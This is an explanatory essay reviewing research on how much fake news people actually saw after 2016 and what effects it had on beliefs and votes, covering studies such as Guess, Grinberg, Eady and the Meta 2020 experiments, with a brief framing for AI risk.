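# When a Feared Technology Harm Turns Out Smaller Than Believed: Online Fake News and Its Lessons for AI Risk

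## What was feared after 2016

Fake news, as the phrase came to be used around 2016, means fabricated or false stories that pose as news and circulate through websites and social media. After the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election that year, many politicians, journalists and researchers came to believe that such stories were reaching mass audiences and changing how people voted. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the worry spread to health. Researchers who later measured what people saw found that, in the United States and Western Europe, the average person saw fairly little fake news, a small minority saw most of it, and its measurable effects were mostly small. They still disagree about what this implies. The episode is relevant to AI because people now fear much the same harm from AI-generated content, and because governments must rank many other AI risks on incomplete evidence, as they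 had to with fake news in 2017.

### The terms

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not anyone spreads it on purpose. Some official bodies define it more narrowly. The British government used "misinformation" only for the inadvertent sharing of falsehoods and "disinformation" for deliberate deception, according to *Disinformation and 'fake news'* (2019), the final report of the House of Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee. The broader definition is better for measurement because researchers can check a claim far more easily than the motives of the person who shared it.

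Fake news is one kind of misinformation. *The science of fake news* (Lazer, Baum and colleagues, 2018) defined it as fabricated information that copies the form of news but not its editorial process or intent. *Social Media and Fake News in the 2016 Election* (Allcott and Gentzkow, 2017) used a stricter test, counting an article as fake news only if it was intentionally and verifiably false and could mislead readers. This test leaves out much of what misleads people, including honest reporting mistakes, rumours with no article behind them, conspiracy theories, politicians' false statements, and reports that are slanted but not false.

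Few researchers judge articles one by one. Lazer and colleagues recommended classifying publishers instead, and most later studies of exposure count visits or links to websites listed as untrustworthy. When Allcott and Gentzkow sampled articles from 65 such sites, they judged just under 55 per cent false, so a visit to a listed site may well be a visit to a true story. This method also misses false stories in reputable newspapers.

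Data & Society's *Dead Reckoning* (2018) describes how the Trump administration also used the phrase "fake news" to discredit outlets such as *The New York Times* and CNN. The House of Commons committee retitled its own inquiry for a similar reason, while Lazer and colleagues kept the phrase because they thought it still described something distinct.

A good part of the alarm about fake news came from confusing exposure with engagement. Exposure is how much of some content a person sees, and engagement is what people do with it in public, such as liking, sharing or commenting. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) explains that most people read without reacting, a small and unusual group does most of the reacting, and what people share publicly differs from what they read alone. Outsiders can get engagement counts fairly easily, but platforms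 rarely release exposure figures.

A persuasion effect is how much seeing a message changes people's beliefs, intentions or votes, usually measured in percentage points. Allcott and Gentzkow cite an estimate that one extra television campaign advertisement shifts vote shares by about 0.02 percentage points, or two votes in every ten thousand.

### From the referendum to the "infodemic"

Oxford Dictionaries chose "post-truth" in *Word of the Year 2016* (2016), after use of the word jumped around the British referendum and the American election. That November, BuzzFeed News' *Viral fake election news outperformed real news on Facebook* reported the statistic that did most to establish the idea of fake news. The reporter Craig Silverman searched for election stories by keyword and on lists of known hoax and hyperpartisan sites, using a tool that counts Facebook engagement. The 20 false stories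 with the most engagement in the last three months of the campaign drew 8,711,000 shares, reactions and comments, compared with 7,367,000 for the top 20 election stories from 19 major news sites. The most popular false stories included one that the Pope had endorsed Trump and another that Hillary Clinton had sold weapons to ISIS.

BuzzFeed's comparison was narrower than its headline, covering only 20 fake stories and 20 mainstream ones. Silverman said in an interview with WNYC Studios that fake news had not beaten mainstream news in total, and BuzzFeed acknowledged in its note on method that the mainstream stories had probably drawn more readers. The nine million engagements also mean little without a total to compare them with. *Misinformation on Misinformation*, by Altay, Berriche and Acerbi, cites an estimate that if each of Facebook's 1.5 billion users had reacted to, shared or commented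 on one item a week, the top fake stories would have made up 0.042 per cent of the activity. That total covers users worldwide, although the stories were about an American election. Counting only American users would make the share several times larger, but still well under one per cent.

Silverman's result also depended on how he classified sites, since his category included both hyperpartisan sites and outright hoaxers. Rogers (2020), in *The scale of Facebook's problem depends upon how 'fake news' is classified*, applied the same scheme to the 2020 campaign and found that the problem had grown worse. Without the hyperpartisan sites, however, reliable news was well ahead.

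Despite these caveats, several commentators combined BuzzFeed's count with surveys in which many people who saw fake stories said they believed them, and concluded that Trump would not have won without fake news. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, called it "a pretty crazy idea" that fake news had swung the election. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist who studies misinformation, took no position on whether it had changed the result but told BuzzFeed that "bogus stories have incredible reach on the network". Eight years later, Nyhan was one of Budak's co-authors on the paper that calls average exposure low.

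In 2017 attention moved to Russia. The Internet Research Agency, a Kremlin-backed organisation, had run Facebook pages and accounts under false American identities. On 1 November Facebook's general counsel, Colin Stretch, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the operation was "an assault on democracy". According to *Testimony of Colin Stretch* (2017), the agency's pages published some 80,000 posts between January 2015 and August 2017. Facebook served them directly to about 29 million people and, once others shared them, to perhaps 126 million. Stretch also testified that the posts made up about 0.004 per cent of what Americans were served in their News Feeds, or one item in 23,000. At Facebook's average of 220 stories a day, that is one item every three and a half months.

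The press repeated the 126 million figure and mostly left out the 0.004 per cent, as Budak and colleagues complain. They make a small error themselves by placing the 126 million before the election, since the count continues for nine months after it. Others again relied on engagement figures. In testimony to Congress held by the National Security Archive, one witness cited "hundreds of millions of engagements" with the agency's material on Facebook and Instagram.

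The senators feared more than a stolen election. In *Senate Intel Committee Releases Bipartisan Report on Russia's Use of Social Media* (2019), the committee's Republican chairman, Richard Burr, said that Russia was "flooding social media with false reports, conspiracy theories, and trolls" to breed distrust of democratic institutions. The committee found that most of the Internet Research Agency's work exploited race, immigration and gun rights, and that its activity rose after Election Day, by 238 per cent on Instagram. Much of this was divisive opinion posted under false identities, which is deceptive but is not fake news as researchers define it. Public debate tended to treat the two as the same.

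British MPs opened their own inquiry in September 2017 and heard 73 witnesses. In July 2018 they warned of a democratic crisis in their interim report, the House of Commons' *Disinformation and 'fake news'* (2018). They went further in the final report of February 2019, writing that "the very fabric of our democracy is threatened" once polarising falsehoods and coarse debate directly affect election campaigns. The web page launching that report was titled *Democracy is at risk from the relentless targeting of citizens with disinformation* (2019). Yet Jeremy Wright, the minister responsible, had told the same MPs that the government still needed to understand "the degree to which people are being misled".

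On 15 February 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO), told the Munich Security Conference, "We're fighting an infodemic". There were then 505 known cases outside China. Tedros said that fake news travelled faster than the virus and was "just as dangerous", but he also asked governments and companies to raise the alarm "without fanning the flames of hysteria" (WHO, *Munich Security Conference*, 2020). The warning spread more widely than the call for restraint. *How to fight an infodemic* (Zarocostas, 2020), published in *The Lancet*, described a global epidemic of misinformation. WHO later gave the word a milder meaning in *Working together to tackle the "infodemic"* (2020), defining it as an overabundance of information, some of it misleading or harmful.

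### The fear as a chain of five links

Behind most of these statements lies one causal story. Written out as a threat model, meaning a step-by-step account of how a technology would lead to harm, it runs:

1. Somebody produces false content and puts it online.
2. Many people see it.
3. Those people believe it.
4. They act on the belief, by voting differently, say, or by refusing a vaccine.
5. Enough of them do so to change an election result or the health of a population.

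Researchers can test each link on its own. They can count false posts and the sites that publish them, and use browsing records and platform data to see who saw what. To test belief, they can show a story to some people and not to others, then compare their answers. Effects on behaviour are harder to test, because voting or vaccination records are of little use without a counterfactual, an estimate of what the same people would have done had they never seen the story. Testing the last link partly means comparing how many people changed their behaviour with how close the result was.

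Some people drop out at each step between seeing a fake story and changing their vote, so a large number at one step doesn't imply a large number at the next. Allcott and Gentzkow estimated that the average American adult had read and remembered one or perhaps several fake stories before the 2016 election. If each story moved votes about as much as one television advertisement, they calculated, the fake news in their database shifted vote shares by hundredths of a percentage point, far less than Trump's margin in the states that decided the result.

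That calculation depends heavily on the comparison with advertising. News of a papal endorsement would surprise a voter more than a campaign ad does, and might persuade more. The database was also incomplete and missed stories that people scrolled past without clicking. But many readers of pro-Trump stories were going to vote for Trump anyway, which would reduce the effect. Allcott and Gentzkow declined to say whether fake news had decided the election, but their calculation shows how persuasive each story would have had to be to do so, a question few commentators had asked.

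Nearly all the early evidence concerned the first steps by which fake news might cause harm. In March 2020 the World Economic Forum (2020) illustrated the infodemic with about 2 million tweets containing coronavirus conspiracy theories, posted over three weeks. *The Washington Post* had reported the figure from an unpublished American government report. It measures production and doesn't show how many people read the tweets or how many other tweets about the virus there were. BuzzFeed's count measured engagement. Facebook's figure of 126 million came closest to measuring exposure, but it estimated how many people may have been served at least one item from the Russian pages at some point in more than two years, and a person can be served a post without reading it.

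There was very little evidence for the later links. Lazer and colleagues surveyed the field in early 2018 and called research on how fake news affects political behaviour over the medium to long run "essentially nonexistent". The evidence that did exist was mostly anecdotal. The Senate committee found that Russian operatives posing as activists had persuaded some Americans to sign petitions, hand over personal information and teach self-defence classes. So the fourth link can hold when someone works directly on particular people, but in 2018 nobody had the data to determine whether it holds for millions who scroll past a headline.

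Some of the feared harms do not depend on the chain. The distrust Burr worried about can grow even if no one believes a given story, since a reader who has met enough hoaxes may start to doubt honest newspapers as well. Allcott and Gentzkow list this doubt among the social costs of fake news, and Lazer and colleagues mention cynicism, apathy and extremism as further possible effects. A few committed believers can also do serious damage without any shift in mass opinion. Evidence that fake news persuaded few voters counts against the five-link story but has little bearing on these other harms.

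Researchers still disagree about how far the fear was wrong. Some, including Budak and colleagues and, more bluntly, Altay and colleagues, argue that most people see little fake news, that a small fringe drawn to it sees most of it, and that public alarm went well beyond the evidence. Others, including Ecker, Tay and colleagues in *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored* (2024), argue that misinformation does influence political and other behaviour, and that its low measured incidence is no reason to treat it as a minor problem.

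David Rothschild, another of Budak's co-authors, attributed part of the dispute to people "talking past each other" in an interview for Undark's *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* The most likely reason, which Allen and Rand give in *Combating Misinformation Runs Deeper Than Swatting Away 'Fake News'*, is that the two sides are often counting different things. Researchers who count fabricated articles from disreputable sites find a small problem, while those who count whatever leaves people misinformed, including a misleading headline in a respectable newspaper or a politician's falsehood in a televised debate, find a much larger one.

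## How much fake news people saw

To measure exposure to fake news, some researchers recruited volunteers who let software log every web page they opened. Others rebuilt Twitter users' feeds from posts by the accounts those users followed. A few used audience panels that also cover television. Almost all relied on lists of untrustworthy websites, and most studied Americans.

### Browsing records

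In *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2016 U.S. election*, Guess, Nyhan and Reifler combined a survey of 2,525 American adults with logs of the web pages they opened between 7 October and 14 November 2016. Using a list of 490 untrustworthy sites, they estimated that 44.3 per cent of adults opened at least one article from such a site in those weeks. These articles made up an estimated 5.9 per cent of all the articles Americans opened on sites devoted to politics and public affairs, though sampling error means the true figure was probably between 5.1 and 6.7 per cent.

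Exposure varied widely around that average. Untrustworthy conservative sites supplied 11.0 per cent of the online news that Trump supporters read, compared with 0.8 per cent for Clinton supporters. Guess and colleagues sorted people into ten equal groups by the political slant of the sites they visited. In the most conservative group, a fifth of the news articles people read came from untrustworthy conservative sites, an average of 91 articles per person in 39 days, or more than two a day. The share was 18.1 per cent in the next most conservative group and ranged from 0.3 to 6.2 per cent in the other eight. The two most conservative groups, a fifth of the public, made 62 per cent of all visits to untrustworthy sites.

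The 62 per cent figure is based on ranking people by slant. Ranking them by number of visits would give the top fifth at least as large a share, and probably a much larger one. Part of the partisan pattern may also come from how the researchers measured slant, since they counted people as conservative if they often read hard-right sites.

Visitors spent an average of 64 seconds on an untrustworthy article, compared with 42 seconds on a hard-news article. They rarely saw corrections. Of 111 respondents who read an article that a fact-checker had rebutted, three also read the rebuttal.

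Researchers disagree about what happened over the next two years. Nyhan and Reifler (2021) found that a substantially smaller proportion of Americans visited a fake news site around the 2018 midterms than in 2016, but their evidence on whether fake news made up a smaller average share of people's news was mixed. Allen and colleagues (2020) studied the period from 2016 to the end of 2018 and found exposure generally stable. The two teams used different lists of sites, which may partly explain why their results differ.

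The fall between 2016 and 2020 is clearer. Moore, Dahlke and Hancock (2023), in *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2020 US election*, repeated the 2016 analysis with 1,151 adults and 7.5 million website visits. They more than tripled the list of untrustworthy sites, to 1,796, and added browsing on phones. Both changes should have increased the number of visits found, yet only 26.2 per cent of adults opened one of the sites. Those who did made 22.8 visits on average, down from 32.1 in 2016. That works out to about six visits per adult in 2020 and fourteen in 2016, assuming the two periods were of similar length.

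The fall was mostly among people with liberal news diets. In the most conservative tenth of the public, 85 per cent opened an untrustworthy site in 2016, and Moore and colleagues found no statistically significant drop by 2020. They mention the platforms' new warning labels as one possible reason for the overall decline but did not test this explanation. People may also have seen more false claims in videos and posts, which a list of websites doesn't cover.

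### Twitter feeds

*Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) matched voter registration records to 16,442 active Twitter accounts and tracked them from 1 August to 6 December 2016. The researchers sampled posts from the accounts each voter followed and counted each political post that linked to an outside page as a potential exposure. Their list of fake news sources included sites that published almost nothing but fabrications, sites such as Infowars whose falsehoods reflected a flawed editorial process, and some doubtful cases.

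Links to these sites made up 5.0 per cent of all the political links in the voters' feeds. One per cent of the voters received 80 per cent of them. Sharing was even more concentrated, as 0.1 per cent of the voters posted nearly 80 per cent of the fake news links that the group shared. Among the other 99 per cent of voters, fake news sites supplied an average of 1.18 per cent of political links, or 204 links in the last month of the campaign. People see only a fraction of the posts in their feeds. Grinberg and colleagues assumed that they see one in twenty, and estimated that the average voter saw about ten fake news links that month.

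The estimate for sharing depends on very few people, since one per cent of the sample is 164 accounts and 0.1 per cent is 16. Grinberg and colleagues think many of the heaviest sharers were "cyborgs", accounts that a person runs with some automation. The median heavy sharer posted 71 times a day, while the median voter posted once every ten days. The median heavy consumer had almost 4,700 political links a day in the feed, more than anybody could read. Heavy consumers must have skipped more of their feeds than ordinary users did, so the top one per cent probably accounted for less than 80 per cent of the fake news that people looked at.

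Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, applied much the same method to the Russian operation that had alarmed Congress. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the election, and asked afterwards how they had voted. The researchers collected all 1.2 billion posts that the accounts these people followed had made in the eight months before election day, and picked out those from accounts Twitter had identified as Russian.

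About 63 per cent of the users had at least one post from a Russian account in their timelines, which scales up to about 32 million Americans. But in the last month of the election campaign, the average timeline contained about four posts a day from Russian accounts, compared with 35 from American politicians and 106 from national news media. The median timeline contained no Russian posts. One per cent of users received 70 per cent of the Russian posts, and ten per cent received 98 per cent. For news media posts, the top one per cent of users received 24 per cent. Few people followed the Russian accounts, and most of the posts reached timelines through retweets by ordinary users. People who called themselves strong Republicans received about nine times as many as Democrats or independents, so the Russian campaign mostly reached people who already favoured its candidate.

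Eady and colleagues then looked for signs that the posts had changed people's views. Survey respondents had placed themselves and both candidates on scales from 0 to 100 on eight issues, such as the wall on the Mexican border. If the campaign had worked, people who received more Russian posts should have moved towards Trump's positions or come to see the candidates as further apart. The researchers found no meaningful relationship of either kind. Their estimates were around 0.05 of a standard deviation, and for 17 of 18 outcomes they could rule out effects above 0.2, a size social scientists usually call small.

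The result on voting is also null but less precise. Compared with no exposure, the exposure people had to the posts was associated with a 0.18-point fall in Trump's vote, with a 90 per cent interval from a 1.15-point fall to a 0.78-point rise. Twitter users were about a fifth of American adults, so a 0.78-point gain among them would come to something like 0.16 points across the whole electorate. Trump's margin in Wisconsin was 0.77 points, and Clinton would have had to win other states as well to win the election.

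These findings are associations, because nobody assigned the Russian posts at random. The researchers couldn't tell which posts in a timeline a person had looked at. They studied one platform and left out the hacking that accompanied the campaign. Since committed Republicans received most of the posts, the results are little evidence of what they might have done to undecided voters. Eady and colleagues suggest that the operation may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had succeeded.

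### Television, video and health sites

Most Americans get much of their news from television, which neither browsing logs nor Twitter feeds record. Budak and colleagues report that when Allen and colleagues included television, fake news websites made up about 0.1 per cent of the American media diet. That diet includes entertainment, so fake news was a larger share of the news people saw. The same review cites a study of web traffic in the United States, Britain, France and Germany from 2017 to 2021, in which untrustworthy sites received between 0.1 and 4.4 per cent of traffic on average. The title of *The limited reach of fake news on Twitter during 2019 European elections* suggests that exposure on Twitter in Europe was also low.

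Researchers who study YouTube have mostly counted extremist channels, which only partly overlap with fake news. In the studies Budak and colleagues review, far-left and far-right sources together made up less than 0.5 per cent of watch time from 2016 to 2019. In the second half of 2020, 6.3 per cent of users accounted for about 80 per cent of exposure to extremist channels. Between 2016 and 2019, less than one per cent of Americans consumed 85 per cent of online vaccine-sceptical content.

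The most recent American figures on health misinformation come from a study of 1,059 adults (HealthDay, 2026) that Benjamin Lyons and others published in *Nature Aging* in February 2026. According to the University of Utah's *Online exposure to medical misinformation concentrated among older adults*, the team logged about nine million page visits over four weeks and rated 78 of 1,055 health sites as low in credibility. Only 13 per cent of participants visited any of these 78 sites, and their visits made up 3 per cent of all health browsing.

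The university also reports that the top tenth of participants made more than three-quarters of the visits. This adds little to the finding that only 13 per cent of people visited at all, since the most active 10 per cent would then have to make at least 77 per cent of the visits. The age pattern is more informative. A commentary excerpted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The older you get, the more likely you are to embrace health* (2026) reports that adults over 60 were more likely than those under 30 to visit low-credibility sites, went more often, and did a larger share of their health reading there. Older people look up health questions more often, but that alone can't account for the larger share.

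According to the same commentary, participants watched an average of 0.73 low-credibility health videos each. They watched about 500,000 YouTube videos in total, or some 470 each, so roughly one video in 650 was a low-credibility health video. The browsing probably dates from late 2023, when the team ran a survey with the same design, so the study can't show what people have seen since AI tools became common.

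*Overconfidence in ability to discern cancer misinformation* (Lyons, King and Kaphingst, 2025) uses data from that earlier survey. It compares 593 people's ratings of 18 headlines about cancer, some of them false, with four weeks of their browsing. People who were ten percentile points worse at telling true headlines from false ones were about three percentage points more likely to have visited a low-credibility health site. Poor judgement may lead people to such sites, the sites may damage their judgement, or both may result from a distrust of doctors.

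In 2016 Facebook clearly helped bring people into the small group that saw most of this material. Guess and colleagues found that 74 per cent of the Trump supporters who used Facebook most had visited an untrustworthy conservative site, compared with 40 per cent of those who used it least. People had been on Facebook just before 15.1 per cent of visits to untrustworthy articles, compared with 5.9 per cent of visits to hard news. By 2020 the figure for untrustworthy sites had fallen to 5.6 per cent, according to Moore and colleagues. Lyons's team found that hardly anyone reached the low-credibility health sites through Facebook or a search engine. Visitors typed the address or came from another site of the same kind.

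Budak and colleagues conclude that people's own demand matters more than the platforms' recommendation algorithms. In a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram, users who were moved to a chronological feed for three months saw more content from untrustworthy sources than users who kept the algorithm. On YouTube, only 0.4 per cent of recommendations led to extremist channels, and many of those channels' viewers subscribed to them or followed links from elsewhere. Demand and platform design are hard to separate, though, since an algorithm learns from what people click. Whom people follow can also matter a great deal. In *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media*, researchers released politically neutral automated accounts on Twitter. The accounts that began by following the right-wing outlet Breitbart ended up with timelines in which almost 15 per cent of links came from low-credibility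 sources. That is several times the rate in the average voter's feed, though each group had only three accounts.

### How the public figures came to look so large

These findings are hard to reconcile with the numbers that journalists and politicians quoted after 2016. Budak and colleagues identify four habits that inflate public estimates of exposure.

People quote view counts for fake news without giving the total number of views on the platform. In 2020 *The New York Times* reported that a deceptively edited video of Joe Biden had drawn more than 17 million views on social media. In the first quarter of 2023, the 20 most-viewed Facebook posts in the United States drew 776.3 million views, which was 0.04 per cent of all US views on Facebook and implies a total of about 1.9 trillion. If every view of the Biden video had taken place on Facebook in one such quarter, the video would have accounted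 for about one view in 110,000.

Counts of the false content people saw don't show what share it was of everything they saw. The clearest example is the Russian posts on Facebook, which may have reached 126 million people but made up only 0.004 per cent of the News Feed. At that rate, someone who scrolled past 200 items a day would have seen about eight of the posts in the 32 months that Facebook counted. The posts could therefore have been a trivial part of what nearly all of those people saw.

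Averages hide how much the most exposed people saw. If a tenth of Facebook users received nine-tenths of the Russian posts, everyone else would have seen one about every three years. The true split on Facebook is unknown, but on Twitter exposure was even more concentrated than in this example.

The last habit is treating engagement as a measure of exposure. Budak and colleagues cite a study of American Facebook links in which fake news sites received 7.0 per cent of clicks on links that people had publicly shared at least 100 times, but 2.5 per cent of clicks in representative data. Studying only the widely shared links would therefore overestimate fake news sites' share of clicks nearly threefold. Budak and colleagues make a similar mistake themselves when they write that untrustworthy sources supplied 6.7 per cent of the political links seen on Twitter in 2016. Grinberg and colleagues give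 that figure for links shared, and 5.0 per cent for potential exposure.

Measuring fake news as a share of everything people see can also mislead, because most of a Facebook feed is family news, jokes and advertising, which voters don't weigh against political lies. Compared only with posts from politicians and national news media, Eady's four Russian posts a day come to nearly 3 per cent, hundreds of times the Facebook figure of 0.004 per cent. The platforms and periods differ, so the comparison is rough, but 3 per cent is probably the better guide to how prominent the Russian accounts were in the campaign at its peak. Budak and colleagues also accept that a tiny percentage of what billions of users see can be a great deal of content.

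### What the counts leave out

Estimates based on lists of websites can be too high, because not every article on a listed site is false. Allcott and Gentzkow found that just under 55 per cent of articles on such sites were false. If that share held for the longer list, false stories from its sites would make up about 3 per cent of hard-news reading in 2016, rather than the 5.9 per cent obtained by counting every article. The estimates can also be too low, because fact-checkers can't find every bad site.

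Researchers also see only part of what people do on a screen. A browsing log records the article a person opened but not the headline they scrolled past inside the Facebook app. Guess and colleagues used logs from computers, which miss browsing on phones. None of these studies covers private messages, so they miss rumours that spread through family groups on WhatsApp. The browsing studies also depend on volunteers who agree to let a company track them. People who distrust institutions may be less likely to agree, and may also read conspiracy sites the most.

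The largest gap in the evidence is geographical. Budak and colleagues counted academic articles that mention both social media and a country by name, and found that the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and the European Union dominate the research. They expect exposure to be higher elsewhere, because some countries have few reliable news outlets, some governments spread falsehoods themselves, and platforms spend less on moderation. In 2020 Facebook spent 3.2 million hours finding and dealing with false or misleading content, but only 13 per cent of that time went to countries outside the United States. As of 2021 it offered its service in 110 languages but had people reviewing content in only 70. These are good reasons to expect a larger problem in, say, Ethiopia or Myanmar, but they do not show how much fake news people there saw.

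### Narrow and broad definitions

Estimates of how much fake news people saw can differ severalfold depending on the list of sites used, even for the same country and year. Grinberg and colleagues' result shows this directly because they separated their sites into grades. The 2018 draft of *Selective Exposure to Misinformation*, by Guess, Nyhan and Reifler, estimated that about one American in four had visited a fake news site. The published version gives 44.3 per cent, apparently because the list of sites had grown.

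| What counts as fake news (USA, 2016 campaign) | Out of what | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites publishing almost only fabricated stories | Political links in voters' Twitter feeds | 0.7% | Grinberg and colleagues |
| Those, plus sites with a flawed editorial process | Political links in voters' Twitter feeds | 3.1% | Grinberg and colleagues |
| Those, plus doubtful cases | Political links in voters' Twitter feeds | 5.0% | Grinberg and colleagues |
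| Shorter list of fake news sites (2018 draft) | Visits to hard-news sites | 2.6% | Guess and colleagues, as cited by Grinberg and colleagues |
| 490 untrustworthy sites (published version) | Articles read on hard-news sites | 5.9% | Guess and colleagues |

All of these definitions still stop at websites with a bad record. Researchers disagree about whether to go further and count anything that misleads.

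The case for a narrow definition is partly practical. Researchers who keep to a list of sites can say exactly what they counted, and another team can repeat the count, as Moore and colleagues did four years later. There is no comparable test for whether a headline is misleading. One reader may find omitted context essential and another may find it trivial, so a researcher sorting thousands of headlines has to make many political judgements. A narrow count also gives platforms something to act on. Grinberg and colleagues found that seven sites supplied more than half of all fake news exposures. They also simulated a cap of 20 political links a day for every user, which cut content from fake news sites by 32 per cent and affected only one per cent of posts by people outside the group of heaviest sharers.

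Those who prefer a broad definition reply that most people who hold false beliefs didn't get them from sites such as Infowars. *Citizens Versus the Internet*, a review of how people cope with false information online, treats the exposure studies as a lower bound. It cites fact-checkers who judged 88 per cent of a sample of the Conservative Party's Facebook advertisements misleading just before the British election of December 2019, compared with about 7 per cent of Labour's. A count of fake news sites would miss these advertisements, though the percentages don't show how many people saw them. The review also notes that fake news sites and partisan outlets such as Fox News influenced each other's choice of topics between 2014 and 2016, so a story can reach people who never visit the site that began it. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) make a related argument using vaccine stories on Facebook,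 and Ecker and colleagues also prefer a broad definition.

The two sides agree on more of the facts than their conclusions suggest. Budak and colleagues, who call exposure low, also write that politicians and the mainstream media are a key route for false claims to reach large audiences, and that television is still people's dominant source of news. They object to blaming social media for what politicians and broadcasters do. The narrow definition fits the fear of 2016 well, which was about invented stories from obscure websites, and there is strong evidence against mass exposure to such stories in the United States. But exposure measured by that definition is a poor guide to how many people are misinformed.

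*Inattention and Differential Exposure*, by Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues, calls the myth that widespread fraud tainted the 2020 presidential election persistent and pervasive. Yet its survey and behavioural data from around the 2020 and 2022 elections show that few Americans have heavily skewed online news diets. Trump made the fraud claim himself, and television carried it to millions of people who had never visited a site on any researcher's list of fake news sources.

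## What fake news did to beliefs and behaviour

A false story that few people see can still do harm if it changes their minds. To test whether fake news does this, researchers need to compare people who saw it with similar people who did not. Some researchers wrote false stories and showed them to volunteers. Others altered people's Facebook feeds or paid them to leave the platform. When researchers could not run such experiments, they multiplied an estimate of how persuasive a story is by an estimate of how many people saw it.

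### Showing people false stories

Few researchers have measured what people do after reading a fake story, rather than what they say they will do. Greene, Brassil and colleagues (2025) did so in *Evaluating real-world effects of one-off fake news exposure*, using a fabricated story about contaminated food. In their first study, of 2,397 people, they invited 143 to a laboratory to taste the foods. Reading the story did not significantly change people's attitudes to the food or how much of it they ate. A second study, of 417 people, showed that this result was not specific to that story. In a third, of 413 people, misinformation that cast doubt on climate change made people less likely to sign an online petition, but the researchers found no effect on two other kinds of behaviour.

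These groups were small. With 413 people split evenly into two groups, chance can produce a gap of nearly ten percentage points on a yes-or-no outcome such as signing a petition. With 143 people, the gap can reach about 16 points. The experiments are strong evidence against the idea that one false story sways most of its readers, but they were too small to detect a story that changed the behaviour of two readers in a hundred. The petition result also calls for some caution, because it was one of three outcomes in that study and signing takes almost no effort.

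Experiments on vaccines have mostly measured intentions. In *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions*, researchers gave unvaccinated people a piece of false information either for or against Covid-19 vaccines, while a control group read something true and neutral about the pandemic. The false information changed neither people's intention to get vaccinated nor any other intention the researchers measured. They deliberately showed each person only one item, citing Allcott and Gentzkow's estimate that Americans saw an average of 1.14 fake news stories during the 2016 campaign. That average is a reasonable guide to a typical voter's exposure, but a poor one for the small group who opened dozens of such articles in a few weeks.

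In Nieman Lab (2021), researchers reported that reading a false story once had small effects in their earlier Covid-19 experiment. They defended measuring intentions first, since people who don't even intend to change their behaviour are unlikely to change it. But they warned that social media users may see the same false story many times, and that repetition can make a story seem truer.

Repetition may also make people more tolerant of falsehoods. In 2020 the psychologists Effron and Raj found that people condemn a falsehood less after seeing it repeatedly. Orchinik, Bhui and Rand (2025), in *Replicability and generalizability of the repeated exposure effect on moral condemnation*, replicated the finding in a study whose design they had registered in advance. If disapproval helps stop people from sharing falsehoods, repetition could help a story spread even among people who know it is false.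 It is unclear how large that effect is outside experiments.

Psychologists have changed behaviour in the laboratory with more personal falsehoods. *Debriefing works* describes experiments in which researchers convinced people that a certain food had once made them ill. Those people were then reluctant to eat it. A false memory of one's own illness is very different from a headline about strangers.

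Fake news seems to have a clearer effect on belief in the story itself than on anything that might follow from that belief. In *"Fake news" may have limited effects beyond increasing beliefs in false claims*, Guess, Lockett and colleagues conclude that many claims about the effects of false news "may be overstated, or, at the very least, misunderstood".

The artificial setting distorts the results in both directions. Participants read a story because the researcher asks them to, whereas a Facebook user can scroll past it, so experiments probably overstate the effect of having a story in one's feed. But experiments may also make fake stories easier to spot than they are in everyday life. *The news we use*, a review of the material psychologists show their participants, found that 35.8 per cent of studies used equal numbers of real and fake stories, although fake news may be under 1 per cent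 of the news people consume. The review cites an experiment in which people who saw mostly real headlines were worse at detecting the fake ones.

### Changing what people saw on Facebook

In 2020 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and a group of academics ran experiments on consenting users around the American presidential election. Meta paid for the research but could not block publication, and the academics had the final say over the analysis and the text. Michael Wagner, a professor whom the project asked to evaluate its rigour, called the studies "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent, ethical, and path-breaking". *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that he also thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

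Two of the experiments changed how Facebook selected posts. In one, users saw the newest posts first instead of those the algorithm ranked highest. In the other, described by Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023), about 23,000 users saw no reshared posts. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports a third experiment, which showed people fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports the most drastic experiment, which removed Facebook or Instagram altogether.

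| Change | Users | Length | Effect on attitudes and behaviour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | Facebook and Instagram | Three months | No significant difference in polarisation, knowledge or turnout | Iyer |
| No reshared posts | About 23,000 on Facebook | Three months | No significant difference in polarisation or in belief in factual claims | Iyer, Princeton SPIA |
| About a third less from like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook | Three months | Seven of eight effects no larger than 0.03 standard deviations | Nyhan and colleagues |
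| No Facebook or no Instagram | 19,857 on Facebook, 15,585 on Instagram | Six weeks, against one week for the control group | Less online participation; polarisation and turnout close to unchanged | Allcott and colleagues |

The feed changes altered what people saw and did online. Users of the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and more on TikTok and YouTube. The share of their Facebook feed that came from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while their exposure to uncivil posts fell by almost half. Andrew Guess, who worked on both feed studies, said in the Princeton SPIA announcement that there was limited evidence of effects on political attitudes or behaviour off the platform.

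As tests of fake news, though, these experiments are weaker than their sample sizes suggest. Nyhan and colleagues report that people in the control group saw an average of 267 items a day, of which 0.76 per cent, or about two, came from sources that Facebook had identified as repeatedly posting misinformation. The experiment removed 0.62 of an item a day, so a large change in belief in false claims would have been surprising. The null result on polarisation is far more informative, because the average user in the experiment saw about 50 fewer like-minded items a day for three months. The researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on all eight measures of attitude, and none of 272 subgroup comparisons was statistically significant.

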